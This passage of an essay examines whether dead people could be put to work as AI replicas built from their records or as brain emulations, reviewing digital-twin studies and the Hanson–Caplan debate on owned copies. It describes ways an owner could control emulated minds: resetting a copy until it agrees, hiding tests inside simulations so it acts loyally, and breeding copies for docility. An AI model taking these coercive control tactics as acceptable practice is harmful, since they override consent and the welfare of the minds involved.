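*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes an early test of resemblance. Researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett, who died in 2024, answered the same ten questions as the model. For each question, participants saw his answer beside four from the model and tried to pick his.

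The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his own answer 51 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 20 percent, and the researchers had expected 80 percent. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs picked correctly 48 percent of the time, according to *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023).

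GPT-3 is now several generations old, and a current model could probably fool more experts. But this kind of test measures resemblance, so an expert can mistake a model's paragraph for Dennett's even if Dennett would have reached a different conclusion.

Kassis also tested resemblance by having four AI models judge which of the four experts an agent was imitating. On short open requests, such as what research to pursue or how to hire, the judges identified the MIMEO expert in 63 to 92 percent of answers, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. They did at least as well with the profile written from memory, so an agent can have a recognizable voice without any of the person's actual records.

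The voice also became harder to recognize as the work became more concrete. When Kassis attached about 7,000 characters of evidence to the same requests, correct identifications fell by 18 to 23 percentage points. On engineering tasks that came with their own materials, the judges picked the right expert only 25 to 31 percent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. This might not matter to an employer, since few people hire an engineer for their writing style.

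Asking whether an answer "sounds like the expert" was a poor measure. Two of the four AI judges preferred answers based on a stereotype of the expert to answers based on the expert's record, and the other two found no difference between them.

### Judgment in new cases

Kassis tested whether the expert files improved an agent's decisions by giving it eight software engineering tasks, such as reviewing code and investigating a failure. He planted 21 problems across four of the tasks. The agent found 94 to 97 percent of these problems in every condition, including when it had no file.

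This is a *ceiling effect*, which happens when a test is too easy to separate the things it compares. If a firm gives a junior accountant and a senior one the same page of simple sums, and both score 97 percent, the firm learns that both can add, but not whether they are equally good accountants. In Kassis's test, the agent without a file missed only about one of the 21 planted problems, so even a perfect copy of Karpathy's judgment could have improved the score by only 3 to 5 points. The results rule out a loss of more than ten points on these tasks, but they can't show whether the files would help with harder ones.

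Kassis then wrote 16 new scenarios that each called for a principle from one of the experts' work without naming the expert. In one, a 100-layer neural network wouldn't train properly. The principle was to restructure the network in a particular way, and the wrong choice was to keep tuning it. Scores were again too high to distinguish the conditions, at 94 to 100 percent in each, because the agent already regarded the experts' principles as ordinary good practice.

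The second ceiling seems more important than the first. Once a field has adopted an expert's best ideas, a base model that has learned the field will already have most of them, which could limit demand for a replica of that expert. The expert's remaining value lies in decisions they would make differently from the model's default. Kassis recommends testing those decisions, with people who know the expert's work as graders. He calls the missing ingredient *taste*, an expert's sense of which problems deserve attention, when a standard procedure doesn't fit, and when there is enough evidence to act.

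Kassis cites two earlier studies that ran harder tests, on skill files in general, most of which have nothing to do with a particular person. In one, curated files raised an agent's success rate on 87 tasks from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. In the other, which used about 565 real software problems, 39 of 49 files produced no improvement. Written guidance can evidently help an agent that has room to improve, though it often doesn't.

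Surveys avoid the ceiling because people disagree about the answers. Researchers build *digital twins* by giving a language model detailed information about one living person and asking it to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They then ran 19 new studies, covering 164 outcomes, with both the people and their twins.

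They scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
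| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The digital twins' accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 achieved by a model with no information about the person. The extra answers improved correlation more, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins were too alike, relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, showed ideological bias and were more rational than the people they copied.

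Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how high accuracy and weak correlation can go together. They split a person's answer to a question into four parts:

answer = question average + person's general tendency + person's specific view + noise

Suppose the average answer to a question is 60 out of 100 and one woman answers 85. Some of the extra 25 points might come from a habit of giving high answers to everything. Some might reflect a view on this question that she would repeat next month, and the rest might be chance. A model that predicts 60 for everyone will be fairly close for most people, although it uses no information about them as individuals.

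Ahn and colleagues used a survey in which people answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Of the variation around the question averages, 6.4 percent came from general tendencies, 54.8 percent from stable specific views, and 38.8 percent from noise. The language model recovered about a tenth of the specific views, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent, so most of what the model missed wasn't random.

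Work decisions probably depend heavily on specific views of this sort. An engineer may be relaxed about most design choices but refuse to accept one type of joint. A general description of her as careful and experienced wouldn't predict the refusal.

When Ahn and colleagues compared models on the data from Peng and colleagues, none, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, beat the best result from the older GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning on people's answers made predictions of their specific views worse. In both datasets, a simple statistical model using the same personal records captured two to three times as much of the variation between people as the language model did. The statistical model had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same question, but the result still suggests that records can contain more information about a person than a language model uses.

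Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-back questions. The best twins reached 78.8 percent accuracy, and the highest correlation was 0.590, three times what Peng and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the held-back questions came from the same survey as the training answers, while Peng and colleagues wrote new studies with unfamiliar material. If so, a replica of a dead engineer might do much better on designs like those in her files than on a type of bridge that didn't exist in her lifetime.

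Kinzinger and Hartmann also found that twins were more accurate when the model was given a person's full record of past answers rather than a written summary of them. This suggests a possible weakness in tools such as COLLEAGUE.SKILL and MIMEO, whose main output is a summary. It also fits with how well keyword search did in Kassis's test.

None of these surveys asked people to do their jobs. Facts constrain professional decisions more than they constrain survey opinions, so a competent base model will agree with a competent engineer much of the time. It remains unclear whether a replica would make the same decision as the engineer when she disagreed with everyone else, and no study here has tested this in a way that could reveal the answer.

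### Skill that nobody wrote down

Work records usually omit what an expert finds too obvious to mention or can't explain. An email might show that an engineer rejected a drawing, but probably not what caught her eye, which alternatives she quickly dismissed, or what would have changed her mind. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), which describes a platform for turning expert experience into material for AI agents, makes the same point about routine records, which it says often leave this out. Its solution is to interview experienced practitioners as well. For each case, it tries to record the context, cues, judgment, action, outcome and the limits within which the approach works.

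Kassis suggests a similar plan for a later version of MIMEO, in which an agent could spend months observing a consenting expert, ask about decisions while the details were fresh, and let the expert correct the result. Both plans need the expert to be alive, so someone who wanted to leave a good work replica would have to start years before dying. A replica of someone who has already died can draw only on the material that person left.

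*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) offers a more hopeful view, arguing that experts' tacit knowledge is present in their behavior even if they can't describe it. A language model can analyze many decisions and their circumstances, infer what the expert was responding to, and explain it to a novice. On this view, interviews may even be the weaker method, because they rely on experts to explain their own reasoning, which they often do badly.

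These positions are compatible if the answer depends on the kind of records a person leaves. Suppose a hospital has kept 50,000 scans with a dead radiologist's reading of each. Every record pairs what she saw with what she decided, so a model could look for patterns that she never described. A negotiator might leave only signed contracts. They record how each negotiation ended but not the tone of voice that led him to wait another day, so a model cannot recover that cue from them.

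Even the radiologist's archive would have gaps, because it contains only the cases that reached her and the choices she made. If she never saw a rare disease, the archive can't show how she would have handled it, and a replica would have to rely on the base model. Its answer might be excellent, but it wouldn't be based on her judgment, and her former colleagues might not notice the difference.

A dead person's archive allows one good test, though none of these studies ran it. Kassis proposes holding back an expert's later cases and comparing the expert's choices with the agent's. A hospital could build the replica from the radiologist's records, leaving out her last two years, and then see how well it predicted her readings from those years. It should also run the base model, without her records, on the same scans. The replica would need to beat the base model on scans where the two disagreed,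 since both would probably match her on the easy ones whether or not her records helped.

### Drive and temperament

A person's drive leaves some traces, such as the times of their emails or the number of drafts they wrote, but a replica doesn't need to inherit that drive. How long an AI agent works depends on the base model and the software that runs it, so a replica of a brilliant but lazy person can work through the night. Most employers would find such a replica more useful than one that faithfully reproduced the person's laziness.

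Temperament is harder to set aside because it affects judgment. A cautious reviewer and a bold one can know the same facts and reach opposite decisions. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested whether language models could infer temperament from writing. They gave four models a person's Facebook posts and had each model answer, as that person, a 60-question personality test measuring openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They compared the results with the person's real scores and with answers the models gave without reading any posts.

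Reading the posts didn't consistently help the models, and neither did reading more of them. The models did best with people whose scores were near the middle. For people with very high or low scores, they often stayed close to the average or did well at only one end of the scale. A replica of a famously stubborn engineer, for example, could be fairly agreeable. This would be a serious weakness in a work replica, since an employer who wants a particular dead person probably wants someone unusual.

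The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are old by now, and Facebook posts may reveal little about how someone behaves at work. Another part of the study suggests that much of the difficulty is in reading temperament from text. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models a person's personality scores instead of the posts, GPT-4 in particular could turn them into consistent answers, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. A replica's builder might therefore learn more about temperament from a single old personality test than from a thousand posts. However, filling in a questionnaire consistently doesn't show that a replica would keep the same temper through a year of difficult projects.

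### If the source is a brain

If a worker were built from a scanned brain, it would no longer matter whether the person had written down their skills. A working emulation would preserve tacit knowledge and temperament because it would copy the machinery that produced them. It would also preserve the person's drive, including its limits, so an emulated engineer might get bored with repeated drawings or be too upset about her own death to start work.

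Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs to preserve a skill. A human emulation that treated all neurons alike, as the fruit fly model did, might lose differences between neurons that expertise depends on. If engineers had no recordings of the living brain for comparison, they could test the emulation against records the person left behind, checking whether it remembered events described in old letters or made the same decisions the person had made.

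Errors in trace-based replicas and emulations would also look different. When a replica lacks information about the person, its base model fills the gap with something plausible. An emulation has no base model, so a mistake in the scan might appear as memory loss, confusion or a change of mood. A conscious emulation might suffer from these problems as well as work badly.

A scan would capture the brain as it was at death, and many people die decades after their best work, some of them with dementia. The engineer's files from her forties would still show what she could do then, so a replica built from them could do her old job better than an accurate emulation of the woman who died at ninety.

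## Which of the dead would be chosen, if any

A hospital group that needs 200 radiologists has to hire 200 different people, and the last few are usually worse than the first. If the group could copy a radiologist, it could put its best one in all 200 posts. The other 199 would be out of work, including the second best, who might be excellent. Employers who could copy the dead would likewise have no use for most of them, even those who had been very good at their jobs.

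### Why copying favors a few templates

In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggested that copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost all the jobs in the economy, provided that either scanning a new brain costs far more than copying an existing emulation, or computers are so cheap that even the earliest emulations run very fast. In both cases, the first people uploaded would have a long lead in experience and employers would already know what they could do, so they wouldn't have to be the most talented people available.

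Hanson later put more weight on talent. In his summary of *The Age of Em*, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive families of copies. He told The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that most emulations would be copies of the few hundred most productive humans. He expects them to be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists. Nobody has data that could show whether a few dozen people or a thousand would serve as templates.

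The direction of the argument is more secure than the numbers, because a small advantage can be enough to win every job once wages are close to the cost of hardware. In the blog post *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson estimated that the best family could take an extra 20 minutes of leisure a day, in a 70-hour week, before it lost its lead over the runner-up, which is an edge of about 3 percent. He thought the true edge would be larger, partly because employers would only want templates of certain ages, which shrinks the pool. But suppose it is 3 percent and hardware costs $2 an hour, as in the earlier wage example. If an hour of the best worker's output sells for $2, an hour of the runner-up's sells for about $1.94, which doesn't cover the cost of its hardware.

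An employer might still want a second template to keep the first one's price down. Hanson thinks it would take about 1,000 scanned humans competing for jobs, along with 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, to push almost all wages to within a factor of four of the hardware cost.

The other reason is variety, since near-identical minds could do as badly at checking work as at creative work. If ten copies of one engineer review a bridge, they will probably all miss the same flaw, so the tenth review adds very little. A review by a slightly worse engineer with different habits could add more.

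Factors other than ability could decide who is copied. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, follows Hanson in expecting employers to copy whichever mind accepts the lowest wage. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects the best candidates to combine productivity with suitable values and suitable views about personal identity, because the most productive arrangement involves constantly deleting copies, which a template who dreads deletion would resist. On Econlib, Caplan asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans.

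Under Shulman's arrangement, an employer would regularly save an emulation's state, find the moment when it was working best, and start a fresh copy from that moment for each short task. The employer could also train thousands of copies in different ways, test them, and use the best performers as templates for the next round. A person's ability when scanned would then matter less than how well their copies respond to training.

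Employers might not need a whole person. Sotala points out that if skills come in separable parts, one mind could master a skill and share it with all the others. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines people connecting mental modules from different uploaded minds, with pressure for the modules to follow a common standard. An employer could then take one dead person's spatial sense and another's patience. This would require knowing which part of a brain does what, while making Hanson's emulations would not. A crude version is already possible with replicas. COLLEAGUE.SKILL keeps work rules and personality in separate files, so a company could use one engineer's rules with another's manner.

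### The dead against living volunteers

For most jobs, a living volunteer would make a better template than a dead person. A dead person's skills stop developing at death, which matters little for a geometer but a lot for a tax lawyer. The skills will be even more outdated if the brain spends decades in storage before anyone can scan it.

Retraining might close the gap, but Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with experience. In *The Age of Em*, the first people scanned are at the peak of their careers, and later ones are young people, who learn better. Many people die old, so an emulation of a typical dead person would have plenty of experience but a limited ability to learn. A replica's owner can update it overnight by switching to a newer base model, but the new knowledge doesn't come from the dead person.

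The dead offer better proof of ability because their work has been in use for longer. If a bridge designer died forty years ago, an employer can see how her bridges have held up, while a living designer's latest work may not have been through a serious storm yet. But the living designer can take a test right away, while the employer would have to pay to build an emulation of the dead designer before testing it.

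A living person can also fill gaps in the record. A sudden death can damage the brain before anyone preserves it. *Nectome*, an essay about the company, explains that when oxygen runs out, the cells lining the brain's capillaries swell and block them. At normal temperatures this begins within a few minutes, and by 15 minutes most of the brain is more or less permanently cut off from circulation. Rapid cooling allows more time to preserve the brain.

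Permission to scan could be easier to get for the dead than for the living. If scanning destroys the brain, a successful surgeon of fifty has to give up her body and the rest of her career, while someone who has already died gives up neither. Permission to make further copies may be easy to get in either case. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argued that any sizable population would include people who would agree to copying with almost no assurances about the copy's fate, most obviously egoists who don't identify with their copies.

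### Hanson's cryonics patients

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. In a 1994 footnote, Hanson wrote that cryonics patients might make up a large share of the first uploads if researchers could more easily get legal permission to experiment on their brains. He suggested in another footnote that patients might want to grant that permission explicitly. He did not claim that cryonics patients would be unusually good workers.

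In a later blog post, *The Future of Slavery*, he says the first emulations come instead from destructive scans of high-income volunteers at the peak of their careers, followed soon afterwards by scans of "the most promising young children".

The accounts differ largely because they describe different stages. Early researchers need brains they can risk ruining, and a surgeon at her peak has good reason to refuse. Hanson himself expected that models that weren't quite good enough would go crazy or attempt suicide. Once the procedure works and employers can make money from it, they have a reason to recruit the people whose work is worth most.

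Hanson hasn't dropped the earlier idea, however. *Member Profile* (Weinstock, 2017), an article in the magazine of the cryonics organization Alcor, reports his prediction that consenting cryonics patients are a likely source of the first generation of emulations. It appeared a year after *The Age of Em*. He may expect both groups to be among the first.

Which group is scanned first could matter a great deal. Copies of a competent but unremarkable cryonics patient could hold millions of jobs ahead of more gifted latecomers if pioneers keep their lead, but would probably lose those jobs to better workers if scanning soon becomes cheap.

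The pool of cryonics patients is also small. In an older post, *We Agree*, Hanson estimated that after four decades of cryonics, about a hundred people had been frozen and a thousand had signed up. Suppose an employer wants someone from the top one in 10,000 of a trade. A random group of 100 people would have about a 1% chance of including one. Even if cryonics patients were ten times as likely to qualify, the chance would be only about 10%.

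Hanson argues that most people who die today have an intact brain until the rest of their body fails, so if preservation were routine, most could in principle become emulations. He also says that people in the future might not want to revive everyone if too many were frozen, but that patients could pay for their own revival by investing beforehand. A patient who did so wouldn't need an employer to choose them, at least until the money ran out.

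In a 1994 essay, Hanson asks anyone who hopes to be copied widely how much they value life when it is hard and alien, whether they can learn many new skills quickly, and whether they can get along with people like themselves. Very few of the dead would have left any evidence on the last question.

### Four candidates

All of this assumes the employer has a brain to scan. An employer with only traces would often choose someone else, as four invented candidates show.

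Suppose a mathematician died in 1950 and her letters have been collected. Her published theorems are in textbooks, so a base model has already learned them. The letters add hunches, abandoned attempts and opinions about which problems were worth working on. They are the most promising material for a replica because they show her taste in problems, and mathematics goes out of date slowly. But her letters typically report ideas after she had them, and her scratch paper was thrown away. An emulation might still have had her way of finding ideas, and Hanson lists mathematics among the jobs that early emulations could do with very crude bodies, but she can't be emulated because nobody preserved her brain.

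A programmer who did five code reviews a day, 230 days a year, for twenty years would have left 23,000 of them. Like a radiologist's archive of readings, they record both the case and the decision. But an approval with no comment could mean that he checked the code carefully or that he barely read it. Much of what he knew about programming is now common knowledge or obsolete. His most valuable reviews might be the ones that explain why the company's billing system has an exception for customers in one province, because no base model could supply that information.

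A hospital's best surgeon, the one colleagues sent the cases they were afraid of, might have written nothing herself. Junior doctors would have written up her operations in standard phrases, and a video would show how her hands moved but not how the tissue felt. A replica built from the hospital's files would be little more than a general medical model with her name on it. If the hospital had preserved her brain, she might be first on the list for emulation, but she would still need a robotic body good enough to operate with.

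One candidate is a call-center worker who left 5,000 recorded calls averaging six minutes, or 500 hours of speech. Since he did his job by voice, the recordings contain everything the customers heard, and the company's records show which of them cancelled anyway. These records cover his work better than those of any other candidate here, though he was about average at the job.

The company has no particular reason to choose him, though. It also has recordings of his several hundred colleagues, and it could train one model on all the calls, giving more weight to those that went well. That model would probably be better than a replica of any one worker. It wouldn't replicate anybody, though his calls would be part of its training data.

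The surgeon and the call-center worker are at opposite ends of both lists, and this pattern is probably common. Employers tend to record work they supervise closely and can measure, such as calls. Senior people make many of their important decisions in corridors and operating rooms, where nobody takes notes. Selecting people by their traces therefore favors those whose jobs produced records, whether or not they were the most productive.

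### Whether AI makes the dead redundant

The strongest objection to trace-based reconstruction as a source of labor doesn't depend on which candidate an employer picks:

1. Traces leave out much of what a person could do.
2. The base model has to fill the gaps.
3. To fill them well enough for professional work, the base model must be good at the job.
4. A base model that is good at the job can do it without imitating a dead person.

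The argument is persuasive for ordinary work. In Kassis's tests, for example, an agent found nearly all the planted software problems without any expert's file. The persona also takes extra work, since someone has to collect the traces, get permission and check that the replica isn't inventing opinions.

Even given the last step, a dead person's traces could still add something. Suppose the programmer's replica and the plain base model each review 1,000 pieces of code and disagree about 30. If the replica is right about 20 of those and the base model about 10, the traces have produced 10 more correct decisions. That is a small gain for one office, but over 10 million reviews it becomes 100,000 more correct decisions, which could easily pay for the reconstruction. If a newer base model is right in half of the disagreements, the gain disappears.

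Even if the gain were real, the company might be able to use the programmer's judgment without running a replica of him. It could work out which of his rules explain the 20 good decisions, add them to an ordinary checklist and give the checklist to any AI system.

Rare judgment is the most plausible exception for traces, the records a person leaves behind. For example, if the last person who understood an old power station's control system died and hardly anyone else had written about it, a base model would have little to go on, and her notes could be worth a lot. But the notes have to contain her judgment. If she fixed faults by listening to the pumps and wrote only "repaired" in the log, the replica would have no more information about the sounds than the base model does.

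The second step of the argument doesn't apply to a scanned brain, because engineers can copy the brain without understanding it and there are no gaps for a base model to fill. The surgeon and the power station engineer could both be valuable if their brains were scanned.

Emulations face a different problem, which is that they would have to compete with other AI on price. *The Age of Em* assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrive, which looks much less likely now than it did in 2016.

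An emulation could also be a very inefficient way to run a mind. Sotala cites estimates of 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second for an emulation running in real time. For an AI that needn't work like a brain, the highest estimate he cites is 10^14. Even the lowest estimate for an emulation is 10,000 times that. If the AI cost 10 cents an hour to run, the emulation would cost $1,000. These are old guesses, and the real ratio could be far smaller, but an emulation would have to be much better at the job to make up for even a tenfold difference. Sotala also notes that a designed AI might never get bored.

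### Working under a famous name

Some customers pay for a particular person. A base model may be able to sing as well as Whitney Houston did, but people who buy tickets to see her hologram want a show with some connection to her. The same goes for SenseTime's staff watching a clone of their founder give a speech. In these cases the redundancy argument fails at its last step, because the base model can't do the job without the persona.

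For this kind of work, fame matters more than productivity or a complete archive. The surgeon would be useless for it because nobody outside her hospital had heard of her. The mathematician might do well as the face of a geometry course, even if the base model did all the teaching. The replica wouldn't have her understanding of the subject, but students might still care that the course carried her name.

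A famous name can be a very easy way to attract users. In its report on the craze around the program by Zhou and colleagues, the South China Morning Post says that people have uploaded the supposed skills of Steve Jobs and Gautama Buddha alongside those of ordinary office workers. Anyone can use Jobs's "product intuition" for free. Zhou told a Chinese news outlet that he had built the program on a whim in under four hours. The Buddha left no writings, so a replica of him has to rely on what other people wrote.

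The free Jobs file is a poor sign for anyone hoping to make money from such replicas. Base models already contain a lot of information about Jobs, and anyone can prompt one to imitate him, so a seller can charge a high price for his name only if the law or the audience treats one version as official. That favors whoever controls the rights over whoever builds the most accurate replica.

Copying also affects this work differently. An employer who needs a million contract lawyers gains from each extra copy of a good one, but a concert promoter may lose money if the same dead singer performs in every city on the same night, because audiences pay partly for the rarity of the occasion. Hanson similarly expects celebrities to matter less in a world of emulations, because anyone could easily meet one but would find it hard to get the celebrity to remember them.

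## Free workers or owned copies

If a hospital could emulate its best surgeon from her preserved brain, it might employ her or own her as it owns a scanner. She would be equally skilled either way. Hanson expects most emulations to be poor but free. Caplan, his colleague and critic, expects most to be slaves in practice. The two argued about it on their blogs in June and July 2016.

Replicas already have owners. The Shandong company decides what its replica of the former human resources specialist does and keeps any value it produces, as it would with any other software. Hanson and Caplan are arguing about emulations, which are still hypothetical but might have minds.

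### Control over pain, actions and income

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson divides ownership of a worker into three property rights: control over the worker's pain, actions, and earnings. A slave is someone whose three rights all belong to another person. Hanson finds four arrangements of these rights in history.

| Arrangement | Who holds the rights |
|---|---|
| Full control | The owner holds all three, and often threatens or inflicts pain to force particular actions |
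| Mixed control | The worker decides many details of the job and keeps some income, and the owner rarely inflicts pain |
| Debt | The worker mostly chooses where to work and live, but owes a fixed sum, a share of income, or both |
| Ransom | The worker, or people close to the worker, buy the rights back, often by taking on a debt |

Slave owners used full control for rowing galleys, digging silver and picking cotton. They used mixed control more for domestic slaves, for slaves who could easily escape or sabotage the work, and for jobs that needed judgment. Under full control, the hospital would assign the surgeon every operation and hurt her if she refused. Under mixed control, she would run her own operating room and keep part of the fees. She might instead owe the hospital $5 million for her scan, which she could earn at a rival hospital. If the hospital held her for ransom, someone would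 have to pay it, perhaps her children.

Hanson treats the difference between slavery and employment as a matter of degree. Free people sell something like mixed control whenever they take an ordinary job, and he thinks a job comes closer to slavery the harder it is to leave. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), the economic historian Bradley Hansen objects to Hanson's calling indentured servitude a form of slavery and says he knows of no historian who considers the two equivalent. Hanson's scale is still useful for emulations, because some might be able to leave a job in seconds and others might never be able to leave.

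### What a copy could bargain with

*Bargaining power* is the ability to get better terms by refusing, leaving or acting together with others. A living surgeon has plenty, since she can turn down a shift, move to another hospital or join a strike. An emulated surgeon might have almost none if her employer controls the computer she runs on.

If she refuses a sixteen-hour shift, the hospital can pause her, load the version it saved that morning, and ask again in a different way. If each approach had an independent 10 percent chance of working, the hospital would have an 88 percent chance of getting a yes within twenty attempts. She would remember only the attempt that succeeded. The hospital could also leave her paused and start a duplicate that hasn't heard the request.

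Copies of the same person will probably object to the same things, so if a hospital offends one, they might all refuse to work. Hanson expects something like this to help the copies. In his summary of *The Age of Em*, families of copies negotiate over labor as a unit. This only works if the employer can't reset them.

Leaving could cost an emulation very little. According to the same summary, the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, over a very wide range. At the $2 an hour used in the earlier wage examples, an emulation running at a thousandth of human speed would cost about $17.50 a year, and would experience that year as less than nine hours. A human on strike needs far more than that to live. But the surgeon would need a few dollars of her own, somewhere else to run, and the power to move herself there. A person who wakes up decades after her death, with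 her estate already distributed, might have none of these.

Some slaves in the past won better treatment through escape and sabotage, and an employer could weaken that leverage too. Hanson expects emulations to spend some of their time in simulations they can't tell from reality. An emulation in an unusual situation would therefore suspect a test and behave loyally. If the surgeon found an open network connection, she couldn't know whether it was a way out or a test by the hospital.

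Her most valuable right would probably be a veto over copying, which would stop the hospital from replacing her with a copy of herself. Hanson notes that a veto would give emulations a stronger sense of owning their existence. It would also mean that the hospital lost something each time she refused.

### Caplan's argument

Caplan set out five premises for his claim that a large majority of emulations would in effect be slaves:

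1. Most people won't see emulations as human, so legal systems won't either.
2. The people who make emulations will choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they will choose out of self-interest.
3. Those barriers aside, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that you don't know what they can do. This is especially true if you can select docile workers.
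4. Copying removes the ignorance. An employer can run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and then threaten all the others with horrible pain if they achieve less.
5. Human control will probably last, because kinder treatment gets more expensive as the number of emulations grows, and workers bred for docility won't organize a rebellion.

Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious. He thinks they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder, so he regards this future as a great outcome for humans. The argument doesn't depend on his doubt, because an emulation that behaves like the original will respond to threats whether or not it feels anything. If emulations do feel something, the future he welcomes would be horrifying.

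Caplan's first premise is a guess that people will treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like videogame characters. He points to episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change at once when a seemingly human character turns out to be a machine. A commenter objected that television episodes are very weak evidence, and recalled a short story in which a man is wracked with guilt after hurting a robot designed to shriek and bleed.

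People would probably sympathize less with copies of those who died long ago, which would make these copies easier to treat as equipment. The surgeon's children might hear the copy of their mother on the phone and hire a lawyer, but an engineer who died in 1950 might have no living relative who ever met her.

Hanson thinks Caplan greatly overrates how much sympathy influences behavior. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson tried to state Caplan's view, including the claim that owners would earn much more from modern workers as slaves than those workers would earn if free. Caplan marked that claim correct, saying the threat to quit has a massive effect on who gets what. He believes sympathy is a large part of what keeps profitable slavery from returning. According to the literature Hanson reads, the main obstacle is that slavery works badly in complex jobs.

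### Whether fear works

According to Hanson, economists who study motivation have mostly found threats of pain useful only for routine physical work. Caplan answered on Bet On It that this research covers free workers, who would quit if terrorized, and not workers with nowhere to go. His example is the Soviet nuclear program, where top scientists worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly.

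Hanson replied that Soviet and Nazi slave laborers weren't known for their productivity. Caplan agreed, but said the camps existed mainly to crush enemies. That is a fair answer about the camps, but it leaves him with only one example of success, the bomb, and nobody can say how quickly the same scientists would have built it if they had been safe.

A commenter on Caplan's post offered a small piece of evidence in the other direction. He had employed the same man twice, first on work release from prison and later as a free worker. The man was less productive as a prisoner, when he couldn't risk disagreeing with his employer because any complaint could send him back to a cell. This is only one case, and the man had presumably gained experience by the second job, but it does compare the same person under both conditions.

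Caplan also argues that slave owners in the past offered rewards so often because they didn't know what each slave could do. Owners who relied on punishment would have wasted a lot of it on people who were already doing their best. For example, an owner who executed everyone whose output fell below the 90th percentile would have had to kill 90 percent of the workforce. With copies, an employer knows that every worker can match the best one, so harsh quotas become practical.

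This works for jobs with a countable output. Peter McCluskey commented that it would require tasks to stay uniform for a long time as the emulations experience it. If they live three or four years in one human day, an owner who checks on them daily leaves them alone for as long, in their time, as one of the longest sea voyages of past centuries.

An owner would also struggle to force good work in jobs like the structural engineer's, because nobody knows in advance how many flaws a drawing contains. The owner could plant some and punish her for missing them, but a frightened engineer can easily protect herself by flagging everything. If the owner also punishes false alarms, she will try to guess which flaws the owner planted. In work like this, an owner gets more from a worker who wants the bridge to be safe.

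### Selecting for docility

Caplan thinks an owner could avoid most of these problems by copying someone who obeys without threats. He argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them. American slave owners sent rebellious people to "breakers" for this reason.

Hanson looked for signs that employers or slave owners valued docility and found little. Personality researchers group docility with passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. Southern slave buyers paid more for men, for artisan skills, and for a guarantee that a slave was healthy and wouldn't run away. Paying for that guarantee looks rather like paying for docility, though Hanson doesn't interpret it that way.

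Hanson's main reply is that docility could only be a top priority if rebellions were frequent and expensive. Owners would then have to either pay for rebellions or accept workers so docile that they lack initiative, and free workers would have an advantage either way. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson adds that the most productive people he knows aren't remotely robot-like, and asks Caplan to name some who are. Caplan had checked a sample of claims from *The Age of Em* and judged most of them wrong. Hanson counted 12 real disagreements among 19 usable judgments, and half of the 12 came from Caplan's picture of emulations as robot-like.

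Averages across people are a weak guide here, however, because an owner needs only one suitable template. Suppose one surgeon in 1,000 is skilled enough, one in 100 is docile enough, and the traits are unrelated. Then one in 100,000 has both. A million surgeons would include about ten such people, and an owner could fill every post with copies of any one of them. If only 100 surgeons' brains had been preserved, the chance that any had both traits would be about 0.1 percent.

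Owners would therefore have much less scope to select for docility from a small pool of the dead than from a large pool of living candidates. But they could also increase docility after the scan by training and testing copies in the way Shulman describes and counting obedience as part of performance.

### Volunteers and the dead

Hanson's other reply is that he expects the first people scanned to be high-earning volunteers. They would live in a world that forbids slavery, and since the scan destroys the brain, they would agree only if they expected decent treatment. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson tells Caplan that either the first people scanned believe emulations are human enough to treat well, or someone kills them against their will.

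A company that scans a dead surgeon's stored brain doesn't have to kill her or persuade her. Some cryonics patients set no conditions before they died. Others may have, but they would have had to imagine the job decades ahead, and a person who badly wants to be revived may not insist on much.

Living volunteers would also have an influence that the dead lack. If a company mistreats its emulations and people find out, the next successful surgeon will refuse to be scanned. People deciding whether to have their brains preserved could also refuse, but that wouldn't protect anyone already in storage.

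Hanson's reasoning makes this gap more serious. He accepts that attitudes to slavery could change, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive slave could fill every job that slaves did. One dead person who had set no terms for being copied might be enough to supply all those workers, however carefully everyone else had negotiated. So for the dead, his case depends on the claim that owning workers is usually unprofitable.

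### When owning workers pays

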